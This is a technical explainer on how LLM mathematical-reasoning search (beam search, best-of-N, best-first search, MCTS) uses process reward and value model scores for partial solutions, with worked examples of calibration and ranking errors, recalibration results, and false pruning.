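# Errors in scoring partial solutions: how step-level beam search and early rejection go wrong

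## Partial solutions, their scores and the ways search uses them

A large language model solves a mathematical problem by writing out reasoning steps until it reaches an answer. The model chooses each word partly by chance, so it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Researchers have built several methods that use extra computation to make more attempts. The simplest has the model solve the problem many times. In others, a second model scores the attempts while they are still unfinished, and a search procedure drops those with low scores and extends the rest. The scores are estimates, and when they are wrong, the procedure can drop an attempt that would have reached the right answer or keep extending one that will fail. Most of this research uses mathematics because a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

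### A worked problem

A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 21. How long is its longer side? One solution takes four steps:

1. The two sides add up to 10, so if the longer is x, the other is 10 − x.
2. The area gives x(10 − x) = 21.
3. This rearranges to x² − 10x + 21 = 0, or (x − 3)(x − 7) = 0.
4. So x is 3 or 7, and the longer side is 7.

The generator is the language model that writes the solution steps. A partial solution is the problem plus the steps written so far, such as the first two. Researchers also call it a prefix, partial path or state. An answer check compares only the final answer, here 7, with the answer key, so a solution that makes a mistake midway but reaches 7 by luck also passes.

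In a rollout, the generator continues a partial solution, here the problem with lines 1 and 2, until it reaches an answer, which the check marks right or wrong. The success probability of the partial solution is the chance that a rollout produced by ordinary sampling ends in an answer that passes. If six of eight rollouts pass, the estimate is 0.75, with a large standard error of about 0.15. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the fraction as a noisy count and trains a scoring model to output a measure of reliability with the estimate.

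### Three targets for one score

A score for a partial solution may estimate the success probability, whether the steps so far are correct, or whether some continuation could reach the right answer, whoever writes it. The three roughly agree on lines 1 and 2 above because most rollouts succeed, the algebra is right, and a correct ending exists.

The generator might instead write line 1 and then try values rather than set up an equation: 5.01 × 4.99 = 24.9999, too large; 5.02 × 4.98 = 24.9996, too large; 5.03 × 4.97 = 24.9991, too large. Every line is true, so step correctness is 1. But the generator needs 200 trials to reach 7 and will hit its length limit well before then unless it abandons the list and sets up the equation. If it does that in one of every twenty attempts, the success probability is 0.05. A correct continuation still exists, because line 2 could come next, so that target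 is 1. A harmless slip in one of the products would lower step correctness to 0 and leave the other two targets unchanged, making the three targets 0, 0.05 and 1.

Correct steps can also lead to a dead end. In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. If the numbers are 6, 6, 6 and 6, the opening move 6 − 6 = 0 is correct but leaves 0, 6 and 6, which cannot make 24. How often a correct step is unhelpful depends on the task. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled steps once for correctness alone and once for being both correct and helpful towards the answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 98.6% of steps in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, but on only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

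A partial solution's probability of success depends on the generator that completes it. A stronger model might abandon the list of trials nine times out of ten, and the correct score for the same partial solution would then be 0.9.

The third target is hard to define because a continuation may always begin with "that was wrong, start again", and then nearly every partial solution qualifies. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, avoid this by giving a solution a reward of 1 only if its answer is correct and its intermediate steps are valid. The value of a partial solution is 1 if some continuation earns that reward, so one invalid step makes the value 0 permanently. Experimenters more often run a fixed number of rollouts and count a partial solution as valid if at least one of them ends correctly, which makes the label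 depend on the generator again. A partial solution with success probability p passes a test of n rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the list of trials, at p = 0.05, counts as valid 19% of the time with four rollouts and 56% of the time with sixteen. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used four rollouts on GSM8K and sixteen on MATH, a set of competition problems, so their standard for "valid" is somewhat looser on MATH.

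### Where the scores come from

A value model learns to predict the success probability, and its training labels can come from checking final answers alone. Yu, Gao and Wang had the generator write 100 solutions to every training problem and labelled each solution 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. They then copied that label to every token (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) of the solution, and so to every partial solution inside it. A partial solution with a mistake in it is therefore labelled 1 if the generator went on to recover, and one with no mistakes is labelled 0 if a later miscalculation made the final answer wrong. The scoring model is a copy of the generator with a small output layer added, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the labels.

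Copying a solution's final label to each of its partial solutions mislabels some of them, but the errors average out. Suppose 40 of the sampled solutions open with the same line 1 and 30 of them end correctly. The score v for that partial solution enters the training loss as 30(v − 1)² + 10v². The derivative, 60(v − 1) + 20v, is zero at v = 0.75, which is the share of solutions through that line that succeed. Yu, Gao and Wang prove in general that the best possible score under this training is the observed success rate. However, their result describes only the optimum, and only for partial solutions that recur in the sample. After the first line or two, hardly any text recurs word for word, so each label is a single 0 or 1 and the score depends on how well the model generalizes from similar partial solutions.

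The method is attractive because it needs few labels. For GSM8K it required 7,473 known answers, one per problem, whereas labelling each step separately would have taken about 2.6 million annotations.

A process reward model, or PRM, learns from labels on individual steps. In the best-known human-labelled data, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), annotators marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. They saw the final answer but no reference solution. The list of trials above would get a long run of neutral labels under these rules, and the first phase of labelling often got stuck in similar runs. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). Other annotation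 rules mix the targets. *AutoPRM* (2024) had annotators look for the first "significant error", meaning a step that is incorrect or that puts the right solution out of reach unless someone revises it, and counted that step and all later ones as incorrect.

Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with rollouts. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight completions from each step of a sampled solution. A step's "hard" label is 1 if any of the eight reaches the right answer, and its "soft" label is the share that do. For the list of trials, the soft label would average 0.05, and the hard label would be 1 about a third of the time. *Math-Shepherd* trained on hard labels, mainly because they fit a standard language-model training pipeline. The resulting scores were used to rank solutions from generators of up to 70 billion parameters, although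 the labels reflect what a much smaller model could finish.

A PRM trained on rollouts is close to a value model, and researchers use the term "PRM" in different ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it only for models that score step correctness and notes in a footnote that others use it to mean a value function. *FunPRM* (2026), which deals with program code, trains its PRM to predict the share of correct rollouts.

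In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained three PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one on labels from people, one on labels from a language model acting as judge, and one on labels from rollouts. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, human labels gave a combined score of 56.5, the judge's labels 46.5 and rollout labels 40.1, although the human dataset was less than a third the size of the others. When the same PRMs picked one of eight complete solutions, the order reversed, at 64.9%, 65.3% and 65.9% correct. These differences are a point or less, and all three PRMs did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). The ProcessBench differences are much larger, and they fit the paper's explanation that rollouts estimate how likely a partial solution is to end in a correct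 answer, which is a poor test of whether a given step is right.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM they released, on hard labels from eight rollouts, and kept a solution only if a language-model judge put the first error in the same place as the labels did. A high score from this model means roughly that the solution is correct so far and that a Qwen model could finish it correctly at least once in eight tries. Cinquin and colleagues use the same PRM to estimate whether a correct continuation exists. Nothing in its training makes the score a success probability, though many users read it as one.

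### Four ways to use a score

Best-of-N makes the least use of it. The generator writes N complete solutions independently, the scoring model rates each, and the procedure returns the one with the highest rating. A PRM produces one number per step, so someone has to choose how to combine them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last step's score is the natural choice when the PRM learned from rollouts, because a forecast made at the end already takes in everything before it, whereas separate judgements of correctness can sensibly go into a product or a minimum. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Cinquin and colleagues found no significant difference between the last score, the average, the minimum and the product, while the sum and the maximum did clearly worse. In best-of-N the score matters at a single moment, after all the writing is over. The losing solutions are still there, and anyone with a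 better scoring model can rank them again. (Early rejection, which stops low-scoring attempts before they are complete, gives this up.)

Step-level beam search scores partial solutions after every step, using two numbers set by the user, K and b. The generator first writes K different first steps. The scoring model rates them, and the procedure keeps the b best and permanently deletes the rest. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which gives K candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. For the rectangle with K = 8 and b = 2, the generator writes eight versions of line 1, two survive, and each gets four versions of line 2. Over four lines there are four selections, each of which removes six candidates. The search can produce a correct solution only if that solution ranked in the top two at every step. Setting b equal to K turns off pruning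 and gives repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions independently. With b = 1, the procedure keeps only one partial solution at each step, so it has no alternative if a choice is wrong. Cinquin and colleagues use K for the number of continuations of each survivor, so their setting of four survivors and six samples means 24 candidates per step.

Search depends heavily on intermediate scores, so the choice of target matters a great deal. Yu, Gao and Wang in effect tested all three targets by training three scoring models for the Game of 24 on the same sampled solutions and varying only the labels. The table gives the share of puzzles solved with K = 20.

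| Candidates kept (b) | Label: the step is correct | Label: the step lies on a path to 24 | Label: the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (no pruning) | 60.3% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 | 53.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 72.7% | 76.7% |

The model trained on correctness works adequately for choosing among complete solutions but very badly for pruning, because its labels don't distinguish a useful opening move from a correct but unhelpful one such as 6 − 6 = 0. The other two kinds of label work about as well as each other. The Game of 24 is an extreme case. On GSM8K, where correct steps nearly always help, 65.9%, 67.4% and 65.8% of the solutions were correct at the last stage of the search with the same three kinds of label.

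Greedy best-first search keeps a list of all partial solutions that have no continuations yet. At each step it takes the one with the highest score, has the generator write several continuations, and adds these to the list. A low score postpones a partial solution but doesn't delete it, and the search comes back to it if the alternatives later score worse. The search ends when the first complete solution appears, and the rest of the list stays unexplored. Going back can take many extra tokens. In the experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, only 52.7% of best-first results were complete solutions, against 98.2% for best-of-N, although best-first search generated about eight times as many tokens. A plausible reason is that scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, so the search keeps returning to short beginnings.

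Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions by repeating four operations. It follows branches down from the problem, favouring those with high average scores but also trying rarely visited ones. At the end of the branch, it has the generator add new steps. It then runs a rollout from there to a complete solution. Finally, it scores the result and updates the average and visit count of every partial solution along the path. If an early score is too low, the branch receives fewer visits, but later rollouts can correct its average while computation remains. In this version, which Cinquin and colleagues used, the scoring model scores only complete solutions. Other versions lack that safeguard. *CMCTS* (2025) uses the PRM's score of an unfinished solution directly as the value of that point in the tree, so it relies on intermediate scores much as beam search does, although it can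 return to a neglected branch.

### Counting successes and counting costs

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is correct. Selected-answer accuracy is the share for which the returned answer is correct. Accuracy cannot exceed coverage when the procedure returns one of its own solutions, but it can be much lower. Over the 23 problem sets of Cinquin and colleagues, eight independent solutions had a coverage of 79.8%, while best-of-8 had an accuracy of 72.7%. Yu, Li and Wang report coverage because, they argue, it is the upper limit of what any final choice can achieve. They also note that the two measures coincide when a reliable check is available in use, as in automatic theorem proving. Accuracy is the measure that matters when there is no answer key to consult, as with a student's homework question.

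A method can produce mostly correct solutions and still solve fewer puzzles than one whose solutions are mostly wrong. Yu, Gao and Wang found this in the Game of 24 with K = 100. When they kept one candidate per step, the search reached a right answer on 84.3% of puzzles. When they kept 25, only 18.7% of the final solutions were correct, but the value model picked a correct one on 98.3% of puzzles.

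Comparisons between methods also need a common budget, which can be counted in several ways. Yu, Li and Wang count complete solutions, so they compare beam search with b survivors to b independent samples. For the rectangle with K = 8 and b = 2, beam search writes 32 lines, while the two independent solutions take eight. In their main experiments K was eight times b, so beam search wrote about eight times as many steps as independent sampling for the same number of complete solutions. Because this count heavily favours beam search, a win shows little about its efficiency, and a loss is stronger evidence against it than a loss at equal numbers of steps would be.

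Counting generated tokens removes that advantage. Beam search with K candidates per step is then compared with about K independent solutions, whatever the value of b, because the generator writes K candidates at each step however few are kept. Yu, Gao and Wang compare their methods this way. Cinquin and colleagues counted 82 million tokens over all problems for best-of-8, just over 200 million for beam search with four survivors and 894 million for Monte Carlo tree search.

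Total computation also includes the scoring model's work. Yu, Gao and Wang mention the extra memory and slower running as a limitation but don't quantify either, and Cinquin and colleagues leave scoring out of their token counts. A scoring model of the generator's size does about as much arithmetic to read a token as the generator does to write one. If it stores its intermediate results between steps, scoring roughly doubles the computation of a beam search. Scoring also roughly doubles the computation of best-of-N, where the model reads each complete solution once. If the scoring model instead rereads every candidate from the beginning at each step of a beam search, it reads ten lines rather than four for the rectangle solution, or two and a half times as much, and the factor grows with the number of steps. Repeated sampling judged by coverage requires no computation for scoring.

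## Ranking errors and calibration errors

Scoring partial solutions takes a lot of computation, and it helps only if the scores are accurate in the way the search uses them. A scoring model makes a ranking error when it puts two partial solutions in the wrong order. Even when the order is right, it can make a calibration error, for instance by giving 0.95 to a partial solution that succeeds 60% of the time. Step-level beam search depends only on the order, but other procedures use the score itself to decide how many attempts a problem gets or when to stop.

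### Measuring the two errors

In the rectangle problem, one version of line 2 sets up the equation and has a success probability of, say, 0.6, while another starts the list of trials and has 0.05. If they score 0.95 and 0.7 respectively, both scores are badly calibrated, but the equation still ranks first, so there is no ranking error. If they score 0.3 and 0.4, the list ranks first, and this ranking error would make beam search with b = 1 delete the better line.

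One outcome can't reveal a calibration error, because a partial solution with a true success probability of 0.95 still fails now and then. Researchers therefore average over many partial solutions. If s is the score and y is 1 when the continuation ends correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score over n cases is

Brier = (1/n) Σ (s − y)².

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the cases into bins of similar score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of successes there:

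ECE = Σ (cases in bin / n) × |average score in bin − share of successes in bin|.

Suppose a model scores 60 partial solutions at 0.9, of which 36 succeed, and 40 at 0.3, of which 12 succeed. The first group's score is 0.3 too high and the second's is exact, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the Brier score is 0.282. Changing 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the ECE to zero, but the Brier score falls only to 0.228 because individual outcomes are still uncertain. Giving all 100 partial solutions the overall success rate of 0.48 also produces an ECE of zero, but they can no longer be ranked. The Brier score rises to 0.250 because the scores no longer distinguish the two groups.

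The Murphy decomposition, a standard breakdown of the Brier score, separates these effects. It takes the variance of the outcomes, adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts the "resolution", which measures how far the success rates at different scores lie from the overall average. In the example with corrected scores, the variance is 0.250, the penalty is zero and the resolution is 0.022. Two scores with the same ECE can differ a lot in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three measures of a model's confidence and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but a measure based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence.

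### Why beam search tolerates miscalibration

Suppose the scoring model outputs g(p) for a partial solution with success probability p, where g is any strictly increasing function. Then g(p₁) is larger than g(p₂) exactly when p₁ is larger than p₂, so the scores rank candidates in the same order as the true probabilities, and the b best candidates are the same. For example, the model could output the square of p, or its square root, and beam search would keep the same partial solutions at that step. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Know What You Don't Know*, before calibrating PRMs, that neither best-of-N nor ordinary beam search needs calibrated scores.

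*Math-Shepherd* trained on hard labels, which require only one success in eight rollouts. A model that learned these labels perfectly would output 1 − (1 − p)^8, where p is the probability that a single rollout succeeds. This is 0.34 for p = 0.05, 0.83 for p = 0.2 and 0.996 for p = 0.5. These outputs are far too high as success probabilities, but they rank partial solutions correctly. However, every partial solution with p above 0.5 scores between 0.996 and 1, so a tiny error in the model's output can reverse the order of two of them.

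The argument also requires the same g for every candidate. Uniform overestimation does not harm a ranking, but real PRMs overestimate some steps more than others. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to steps that look plausible but are wrong. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even in failed solutions. If a fluent but mistaken line with p = 0.1 gets 0.9 and a clumsy but correct one with p = 0.6 gets 0.8, overestimation has produced a ranking error.

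### Decisions that depend on the number

The simplest case is a fixed threshold, such as stopping every attempt that scores below 0.5 in order to drop those more likely to fail than succeed. If the model outputs the square root of p, the true probability of success, this rule keeps every attempt with p of at least 0.25. A system might also answer "I don't know", or pass the problem to a stronger model, when its best partial solution scores below 0.1. With inflated scores, it would almost never do so.

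To compare partial solutions of different lengths, a search also needs scores on a common scale. Suppose scores run 0.2 too high after two lines and are exact after eight. Candidates of equal length stay in the right order, but a two-line beginning with p = 0.5 scores 0.7 and beats an eight-line one with p = 0.6. Step-level beam search avoids this error because it compares candidates with the same number of steps. Best-first search does not. In the experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, falling scores, an error of this type, probably sent it back to short beginnings. The choice of scale also affects which branches a search explores. In *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for tree search in mathematics, one scoring option divides the log-probability of a step by a power of its length, and raising the exponent makes the search go deeper.

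Averaging has a similar effect in Monte Carlo tree search. If rollouts below one branch score 0.9 and 0.1, and those below another score 0.4 and 0.5, the first branch has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.45. Taking the square root of each score changes the averages to 0.63 and 0.67, so the second branch now leads, even though the four scores stay in the same order.

Calibration matters most when the score sets a budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. For at least one success with probability C, that has to be at most 1 − C, which gives

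N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. With C = 0.99, a score of 0.5 leads to 7 samples. If the true p is 0.1, the problem takes 44, and 7 samples contain a correct answer only about 52% of the time. The opposite mistake, a score of 0.1 where p is 0.5, spends 37 samples more than necessary but does not miss the target. Costs climb steeply at the low end, with 90 samples at p = 0.05 and 459 at p = 0.01. The formula also concerns coverage alone, and Park and colleagues assume for their accuracy guarantee that the final selection is perfect.

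Even a calibrated score can lead to the wrong sampling budget. Suppose half the problems that score 0.5 have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.1. The score is calibrated because half of all attempts succeed, but 7 samples per problem produce a correct answer for only 76% of the problems. Reaching 99% on average would take 38 samples per problem. Setting a budget therefore requires a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses its reliability output as that measure.

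### Perfect calibration with no ranking

The same two kinds of problem show that calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. Suppose the generator writes ten solutions to a problem with p = 0.9, of which nine are correct, and ten to a problem with p = 0.1, of which one is correct. A scoring model gives every solution its problem's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.09, which is very good. But all ten solutions to a problem have the same score, so using the scores to pick one is no better than picking at random.

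The usual measure of ranking, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also misses this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has ten correct and ten incorrect solutions, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the correct solution comes from the easy problem and the incorrect one from the hard problem, so the correct one scores higher. In one pair, the problems are swapped and the incorrect solution scores higher. The other 18 pairs each come from a single problem and are ties. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it is only 0.5 within each problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counts to separate the two abilities.

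*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) gives the general formula. The pooled AUROC is λ times the AUROC within problems plus (1 − λ) times the AUROC between problems, where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. Here λ is 0.18. In a test set of 500 problems with equally many solutions each, λ is at most 1 in 500, so the pooled AUROC almost entirely measures how well the scores separate easy problems from hard ones. With one solution per problem, λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC measures only that separation.

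Bulut then tested how high such a figure can go without looking at the solution. The test used 192,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and scored each one by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from the model's internal activity after only four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems.

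He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. They sampled 32 solutions per question from four open models and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct from the model's internal activity about 15% of the way through each solution. They tested the probe on new questions, first by comparing solutions across questions, as is usual, and then by comparing only solutions to the same question. Averaged over the four models, AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a set of logic puzzles. The usual test thus greatly overstated how well the probe could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones to the same question. The one clear exception was a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K, where AUROC fell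 only from 0.63 to 0.62.

These were probes of internal activity rather than PRMs, but a value model trained on final answers can take the same shortcut. It is trained on thousands of problems that vary widely in difficulty, so learning which ones are hard lowers its squared error even if it learns nothing about the solutions. He and colleagues removed the shortcut by training on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question. The resulting scorer's AUROC within questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for a probe trained on pooled data. Part of the gain comes from timing, because the new scorer reads the last phase of the solution, while the pooled probe reads it a quarter of the way through, where scores are weaker. A pooled probe that read the activity just before the answer reached 0.92 in its best case.

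Other measures show smaller gaps. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of a model's certainty about its next token on five models, and in all 20 combinations certainty distinguished between questions better than between answers to the same question. Within questions, the signal was close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B and fairly strong for Gemma 4-E4B. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 for three confidence estimates on nine benchmarks and four models, after holding difficulty constant. It did this by comparing attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, which is less strict than comparing attempts at the same question. It also used complete attempts, which carry more information than the first 15% of a solution.

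Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had models rate their own solutions in four ways and used the ratings as weights in a vote among the answers. Asking for a rating of 0 or 1 gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling, but ranked the correct solution higher in only 52.2% of pairs from the same question. Using the probability that the model assigns to its solution being true gave a worse ECE, 0.030, but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. With ten solutions per question, the first method used 10% fewer samples than an unweighted vote would have needed for the same accuracy, and the second used 46% fewer.

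### Recalibrating process reward models

Park and colleagues measured how far PRM scores are from success probabilities and then tried to correct the scores. For each of 500 problems from the MATH training set, a generator wrote eight solutions. To estimate p, they ran eight rollouts from every partial solution within these. They did this for six generators, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and they also used the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and ReasonEval. They tested on MATH500, which resembles the calibration data, and on 60 much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

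The Qwen and Shepherd PRMs consistently overestimated the probability of success, more so for weak generators and on AIME. Park and colleagues also computed a Brier score that counts only overestimates. For the Qwen PRM, this score is 71% to 92% of the full Brier score on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. One cause is that the probability of success depends on which generator will continue the steps, which the PRM's input doesn't specify.

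The usual fix for calibration errors is temperature scaling. A PRM computes two raw numbers, one for "good" and one for "bad", and converts them into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides both numbers by a constant T, chosen on calibration data. A large T pulls all scores towards 0.5, but no positive T can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If the PRM gives 0.9 to partial solutions that almost always fail, the corrected score is still over 0.5. Park and colleagues also tried two more flexible methods, isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, and histogram binning, which replaces a score with the success rate of its bin. Both could correct uniform overconfidence, such as the PRM's overconfidence in the 1-billion-parameter Llama's solutions to MATH500. They did poorly on AIME because they correct a given raw score the same way on every problem, and a raw 0.9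 corresponds to a different success rate on an AIME problem than on an easy one.

Park and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the PRM itself, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step. They added small trainable components to every fourth layer and replaced the single output with three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The training loss for quantile β is β times the error when the output is below the observed rate and 1 − β times the error when it is above. For the 10% quantile, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the output settles at a level that about nine in ten comparable partial solutions exceed. This is the cautious estimate that the budget formula needs. The median is the corrected score, and the table gives its ECE for the Qwen PRM.

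| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

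The AIME figures overstate how good the calibration is. The smallest Llama solves 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a model that predicts almost zero everywhere gets a tiny ECE. A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally, regardless of how many cases it holds, gives larger errors on AIME, up to 0.40 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On MATH500, the fine-tuning slightly increased this equal-weight error for two of the six generators.

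A follow-up casts more doubt on how well the correction carries over to harder problems. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) used conditional optimal transport to learn the whole range of quantiles at once, with a guarantee that a higher quantile never gets a lower value. They compared this with quantile regression that trains one linear layer on the PRM's internal activity and leaves the PRM unchanged. For the R1-distilled Qwen-7B on AIME, their method left an ECE of 0.42 and the linear version 0.43, compared with 0.07 in Park and colleagues' results. The evaluations are not directly comparable, because the starting errors also differ (0.77 compared with 0.51). Still, success on AIME may depend on training the PRM itself. On MATH500, their method cut ECE by an average of 70%, although that evaluation included the data used for training.

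Park and colleagues used the corrected scores for adaptive best-of-N. Before the generator starts, the PRM scores the problem, and the formula converts the 10% quantile into a number of samples between 1 and 64, with C = 0.99. The original PRM then picks the answer. With uncorrected Qwen scores, the formula assigned about one sample per problem on MATH500, which implies scores of 0.99 or more for nearly all of them. Accuracy was no better than with a single attempt. The next table shows the MATH500 results with corrected scores, in per cent, with the share of the full budget in brackets.

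| Generator | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Adaptive best-of-N | Beam search | Adaptive beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 46.2 (64%) | 53.6 | 53.2 (99%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 62.2 (36%) | 66.4 | 67.4 (67%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 (25%) | 80.6 | 81.0 (60%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 83.7 (23%) | 86.8 | 85.6 (58%) |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 67.3 | 82.4 | 80.4 (34%) | 70.2 | 85.4 (40%) |
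| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 85.7 (31%) | 82.8 | 87.4 (37%) |

Adaptive best-of-N scores 0.7 to 2.2 points lower than best-of-N with a full 64 samples, and uses 36% to 77% fewer samples. A fixed budget of 15 or 20 samples per problem might also have come close to the full-budget score. On AIME, though, the procedure used 91% to 100% of the budget, because the formula gives the most samples to problems the generator will probably never solve. The smallest Llama received all 64 samples on every AIME problem and solved under 2% of them. Park and colleagues note that a system could give up on such problems instead.

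Correcting the scores also mattered less with the Shepherd PRM, whose uncorrected scores led to about five samples per problem. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 54.2% on MATH500 with those five samples, and 54.5% with corrected scores and 16 samples.

Best-of-64 also tests ranking within problems, since a score that only reflected how easy a problem was would leave accuracy at the level of one attempt. The badly calibrated Qwen PRM clearly passes this test, more than doubling the smallest Llama's accuracy. ReasonEval was the best calibrated of the three PRMs before correction, but it often fails the test. Using it to choose among 64 solutions from the R1-distilled Qwen-7B lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 62.8%, so it tended to favour wrong solutions. Correcting the calibration of its scores doesn't fix this. Ma and colleagues also list the original PRM's ranking quality as a limit on their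 method.

The beam search in the table keeps eight partial solutions and writes eight continuations of each. The adaptive version in the table writes fewer continuations when the corrected scores are high, and another version keeps fewer partial solutions. To save time, Park and colleagues selected candidates only at every fifth step and ran each experiment once. For the first four generators, accuracy changes by about a point or less. For the two R1-distilled models it rises, by 15 points in one case, although the search does less than half the work. Better calibration alone would explain the reduced work but hardly a gain of that size. One possible reason for the gain is that with fewer candidates, the search is less likely to select a bad one because of a wrongly high score. The results with ReasonEval fit this explanation. On 100 MATH problems, the R1-distilled Llama-8B got 35% right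 with full beam search, about half the 67% it gets with one attempt on MATH500, and 83% with the adaptive version.

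## How correct partial solutions are pruned and doomed ones kept

A search that selects candidates by score can make two mistakes. False pruning drops a valid partial solution, one that could still lead to the right answer, because its score is too low. False retention keeps a doomed partial solution, one that will fail, because its score is too high. In the rectangle problem, dropping the line that sets up the equation would be false pruning. Keeping a first line that makes the two sides add up to 20 would be false retention, unless the generator later corrects the error.

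### Fixed places and fixed thresholds

In a beam of fixed width, keeping a doomed candidate can force the search to drop a valid one. Suppose K = 8 and b = 2, and exactly two of the eight versions of line 1 are valid. If the search keeps one doomed version, it has only one place left and must drop a valid one. In general, if V of the K candidates are valid and d of the b survivors are doomed, the search drops V − b + d valid candidates, so it drops one more for each additional doomed survivor. Some of these errors would happen even with perfect scores. With V = 5 and b = 2, the search would still drop three valid candidates, and with V = 1 it would have to keep a doomed one to fill its second place.

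A threshold treats each candidate separately, so keeping a doomed one doesn't push out a valid one. The user can adjust the threshold to make one mistake rarer, but the other becomes more common. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are valid, and scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for doomed candidates and 1 for valid ones. The table gives the average number of mistakes at three thresholds.

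| Threshold | Valid candidates dropped, of 5 | Doomed candidates kept, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 47.5 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 79.9 |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 keeps 1.7 more valid candidates and 32 more doomed ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute it takes to extend a doomed candidate. With a beam, the user makes a similar tradeoff only by changing b. A fixed threshold may also keep no candidates on a hard problem and nearly all of them on an easy one.

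### Why a selection failure is final

Keeping one doomed partial solution rarely decides the outcome, because the next selection can still remove it. But it wastes computation and lowers the chance of success. Suppose a search keeps one valid partial solution and one doomed one, and writes four continuations of each. If a continuation of a valid partial solution stays valid 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of its four continuations is valid is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. With eight continuations of valid partial solutions, the chance would have been 94%.

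A selection failure is a step where the search had valid candidates but kept none of them. Beam search can't recover from this, even with better scores at later steps, because every later candidate continues one of the survivors and none of these can reach the right answer. Best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search can still return to branches they passed over, whereas beam search deletes them. Yu, Li and Wang traced most of their beam search's unsolved problems to selection failures.

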